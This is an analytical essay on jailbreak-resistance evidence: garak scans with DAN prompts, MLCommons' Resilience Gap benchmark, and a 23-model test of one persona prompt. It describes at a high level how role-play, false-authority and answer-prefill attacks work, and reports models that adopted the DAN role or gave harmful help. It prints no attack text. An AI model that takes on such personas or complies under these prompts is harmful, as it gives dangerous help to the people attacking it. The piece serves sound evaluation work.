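The most direct evidence about DAN comes from scans published by AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities. The scans used garak, a program that sends stored attacks to a model and checks its responses. One of garak's tests draws on about 700 jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' study of online forums. AVID ran 256 of these prompts on each model through the hosting company Together AI.

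| Model | Passed, out of 256 | Share passed |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 100 | 39% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 | 100 | 39% |
| rnj-1-instruct | 95 | 37% |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501 | 52 | 20% |

In the table, garak counted 61% of gpt-oss-20b's responses to jailbreaks from 2023 as failures because they contained none of the stock refusal phrases on its detector's list, which comes from old ChatGPT conversations. A response can fail this test even if it refuses in other words or is harmless or confused, so the scans don't show that the jailbreaks succeeded 61% of the time.

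Many of the prompts may not have asked for anything harmful. garak describes its DAN prompts as attempts to stop safeguards from applying later in the conversation. If the scan sends only this opening message, it counts a model that agrees to be DAN as a failure, even though the model hasn't yet been asked a forbidden question. The model might still refuse to answer one, as ChatGPT did when Vice's reporter got it to play the character.

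The scores still allow rough comparisons because the models were given the same kind of test. With 256 prompts, a score near 39% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so gpt-oss-20b and rnj-1 score too close together to rank. Mistral Small's lower score in AVID's scan is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could reflect a different style of refusing, because the detector can't distinguish that from complying more often.

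A second garak test shows how much the detector matters. It sends 127 variations on DAN 11.0, made by recombining parts of the prompt, and checks each response with two detectors. One searches for the listed refusal phrases. The other looks for labels such as "DAN:" that suggest the model has adopted the character, and counts a response without one as a pass.

| Model | No DAN label, out of 127 | Contains a stock refusal, out of 127 |
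|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 127 | 67 |
| rnj-1-instruct | 0 | 45 |
| LFM2-24B-A2B | 4 | 10 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0 | 27 |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501 | 0 | 2 |

In AVID's scan, the label detector found no DAN label in gpt-oss-20b's responses to any version of the prompt. The refusal detector found stock refusals in only 67 responses. Someone would have to read the other 60 to determine whether they were refusals in unusual wording, harmless replies, or compliance without the label.

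The detectors' results differ in the opposite direction for rnj-1, a model from Essential AI. All 127 of its responses in AVID's scan contained a DAN label, but 45 also contained a refusal phrase. A response could contain both if the model answered once as itself and once as DAN, as the original prompt demanded, or if it refused in character. A developer could therefore report a pass rate of 0% or 35% for the same responses, and neither figure would show how many of them were harmful.

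garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* acknowledges that a detector that looks for fixed markers can miss cases without them. garak also has a newer detector that uses a model trained to recognise refusals in varied wording. This should reduce the problem with old ChatGPT phrases, but a response that isn't a refusal may still be harmless.

The clearest result is that gpt-oss-20b never used the DAN label, while the other four models, including Gemma 3n, LFM2 and Mistral Small in AVID's tests, almost always did. OpenAI's training seems to have made its model unusually resistant to taking on the DAN role. It's less clear how much harmful help that prevented.

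### MLCommons' Resilience Gap

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models with a design that fixes one of these problems. They put the same requests to each model with and without a jailbreak and compared the results. The comparison produces a number that MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, calls the Resilience Gap:

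Resilience Gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses under attack

If a model responds safely to 95% of plain requests and 70% of jailbroken ones, its gap is 25 percentage points. A gap of zero means that the attacks made no difference on average, but the model may still be unsafe. In 2023 Dolly refused so few plain requests that it answered almost as many questions without a jailbreak as with one, which would give it a small gap.

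Maple and colleagues used 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, from violent crime to defamation. To select them, they ran about 12,000 public test prompts on 12 models and kept those that produced an unsafe response from at least two. They favoured requests that most of the other models had handled safely, and two people made the final choice. They then applied 12 published types of attack, but excluded one from the results after finding a fault in how their judge handled it.

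Across all eight models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for jailbreak prompts. The rate changed most for violent crime, rising from 1.56% to 16.67%, while the rate for sexual content fell slightly, from 20.31% to 17.67%. The models had less resistance to lose on subjects where they already answered many plain requests.

Role-play and template attacks worked best, producing unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% for attacks that encoded or slightly altered the request. This is the best recent evidence that the approach behind DAN remains useful against open-weight models. But MLCommons doesn't publish each model's results by attack type, so readers can't tell which models were most vulnerable to role-play.

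The three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer that MLCommons classed as "accessible" had an average gap of about 21 points. That average may be somewhat too high because the researchers used one of the three, Qwen 2.5 7B, to generate prompts for an attack and choose the most effective settings. Larger models did better on this measure. The gap for gpt-oss-120b was 3.3 points, and Gemma 4 31B, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under an attack than without one.

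Sampling error could explain some of the small gaps. If a model gives unsafe responses to about 11% of 264 requests, the margin of error on that rate is roughly 4 percentage points. A gap of 3.3 points is therefore hard to distinguish from zero.

The judge is a bigger worry, because it missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones when Maple and colleagues compared it with human labels. At those error rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of responses even from a perfectly safe model. The benchmark measured only 18.65% unsafe responses under attack, so the judge's error rates on the full test must have been different. The human-labelled sample probably contained more difficult cases. The benchmark is therefore probably more accurate than those error rates suggest, but the size of the errors in the published results is unknown.

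### Why DeepSeek-V4-Pro did well in one test and failed another

MLCommons' attacks did not make V4-Pro less safe, but FAR.AI defeated the model completely with one public prompt. Both results can be correct because MLCommons averaged over 11 attacks, while FAR.AI reported the success of a single prompt known to have worked on the previous model.

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of plain requests. Ten jailbreak prompts cause it to refuse every request, and an eleventh causes it to answer every request unsafely. The average rate of unsafe answers under attack is 1 ÷ 11, or 9.1%. The Resilience Gap, which is the rate of safe responses to plain requests minus the rate under attack, is 90% − 90.9% = −0.9 points. The model therefore appears slightly safer under attack, even though one of the prompts works every time.

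The tests also had different baselines. V4-Pro had refused all of FAR.AI's requests without a jailbreak, so a jailbreak could only make it less safe. MLCommons chose requests that at least two models had answered unsafely, which left room for the rate of unsafe answers to fall.

A jailbreak can actually reduce unsafe answers, because some models recognise its style and refuse requests they would otherwise have answered. In a separate test of 23 models with one unpublished jailbreak prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of 179 dangerous-sounding requests when asked plainly, mostly describing the information as public knowledge. It answered none with the jailbreak, so its Resilience Gap would be about −8 points.

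But V4-Pro might have scored well for less reassuring reasons. Maple and colleagues suggest that a model may fail to interpret a disguised request, or the judge may fail to interpret a disguised answer. They could not tell which explanation applied to the models with negative gaps. Checking the answers by hand and publishing the results for the most effective attack would help.

### Whether resistance is improving

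The test of 23 models is useful for comparing generations because it used the same prompt throughout. The prompt combined a persona with false authority and other published techniques, and its author first got it working in September 2025. The author tried it once with each of 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. An answer counted as a success only if another AI model gave it the highest possible score for being specific and convincing.

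Moonshot's models improved a great deal between K2.5 and K3:

| Model | Success rate without reasoning | Success rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Kimi K3 | About 20% | 0% |

K3 was more resistant even without reasoning, so reasoning can't explain all of its improvement, though it did help. When K3 reasoned first, its reasoning explicitly identified the prompt as an attempted jailbreak in at least 86% of cases, so a filter on the service is unlikely to account for most of the result.

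Reasoning doesn't protect every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash were also jailbroken when they reasoned, and seemed to use the extra reasoning to add harmful detail. The benefit apparently depends on whether the model was trained to use its reasoning for safety. Someone with a private copy of K3 could also turn reasoning off, which would return the model to the 20% figure.

The improvement may be narrow, because Moonshot could have trained K3 against prompts of this kind without making it much more resistant to others. The author had begun warning developers about the prompt in September 2025, and other people had published jailbreaks based on similar ideas before K3 came out. In the government tests, K3 also attempted hacking tasks without any jailbreak, and its successor's resistance failed almost completely when FAR.AI wrote the beginning of its answers.

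The test found signs of progress elsewhere. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 was more resistant than many earlier open models, while Llama 4 Maverick and all the DeepSeek models tested failed nearly every time. Among closed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on every request, but the newer Claude models tested answered none. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 also did well, but the company's service blocked all 179 requests when the model reasoned, so much of its success probably came from filters that wouldn't protect a downloaded model.

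Comparing different editions of a benchmark is much less informative. MLCommons reported an average gap of 19.8 points in its previous edition and 7.57 in October 2026. Maple and colleagues caution against reading this drop as progress because they changed the models, requests, attacks and judge between editions. Their three smallest models had an average gap close to the old figure.

The best-supported conclusion is that some newer open-weight models resist some reusable prompts much better than their predecessors did. K3's result is good evidence for this, and it matters to anyone who copies jailbreak prompts from the internet. There is much weaker evidence that newer models better resist attackers who control the whole conversation.

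### Comparison with models that had published red-teaming

If publishing red-teaming made models safer, gpt-oss should resist attacks better than open-weight models whose developers published less, and in some tests it does. The smaller gpt-oss model never adopted the DAN label in AVID's test, and researchers at the University of Chicago needed about 15 hours to jailbreak it with prompts alone. Struppek and colleagues also found stronger safeguards in the larger model than in most of the others they attacked.

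Other results don't fit the pattern. The smaller gpt-oss model and AVID's entry for Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 have identical scores on the forum jailbreaks. Moonshot had already published red-teaming of the original K2 when it released this version, so it is debatable whether the version counts as released without published red-teaming. In MLCommons' test, gpt-oss-120b lost slightly more of its safety under attack than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, although FAR.AI jailbroke V4-Pro with a recycled prompt.

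Even a consistent advantage for gpt-oss would not show that publishing red-teaming results caused it. OpenAI has more money and more experience with jailbreaks than most developers of open-weight models, and it trained gpt-oss to reason about a safety policy before answering. A company that invests heavily in safety is also more likely to have results it wants to publish. The models differ in size, age and training data, and there are too few of them to separate the effects of these factors.

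Differences in resistance among closed models are just as hard to explain by whether developers publish safety results. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models varied more than a hundredfold. All four came from companies that had published safety results for at least some of their models. Any effect of publication is evidently small compared with the effects of other differences between developers.

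Testing can make a model more resistant if the developer fixes the weaknesses it finds, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. The developer can do this without publishing the results. Publication might add pressure to fix the weaknesses, or help outside researchers notice attacks that the developer missed, but showing this would require different evidence. Researchers could follow the same companies over several releases as they started or stopped publishing, and test each model with the same attacks.

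The content of the publication would matter too. Moonshot could have tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on FAR.AI's direct requests and accurately published, as a safety result, that the model answered only 0.3% of them. Readers would have learned almost nothing from that about how the model behaves under attack.
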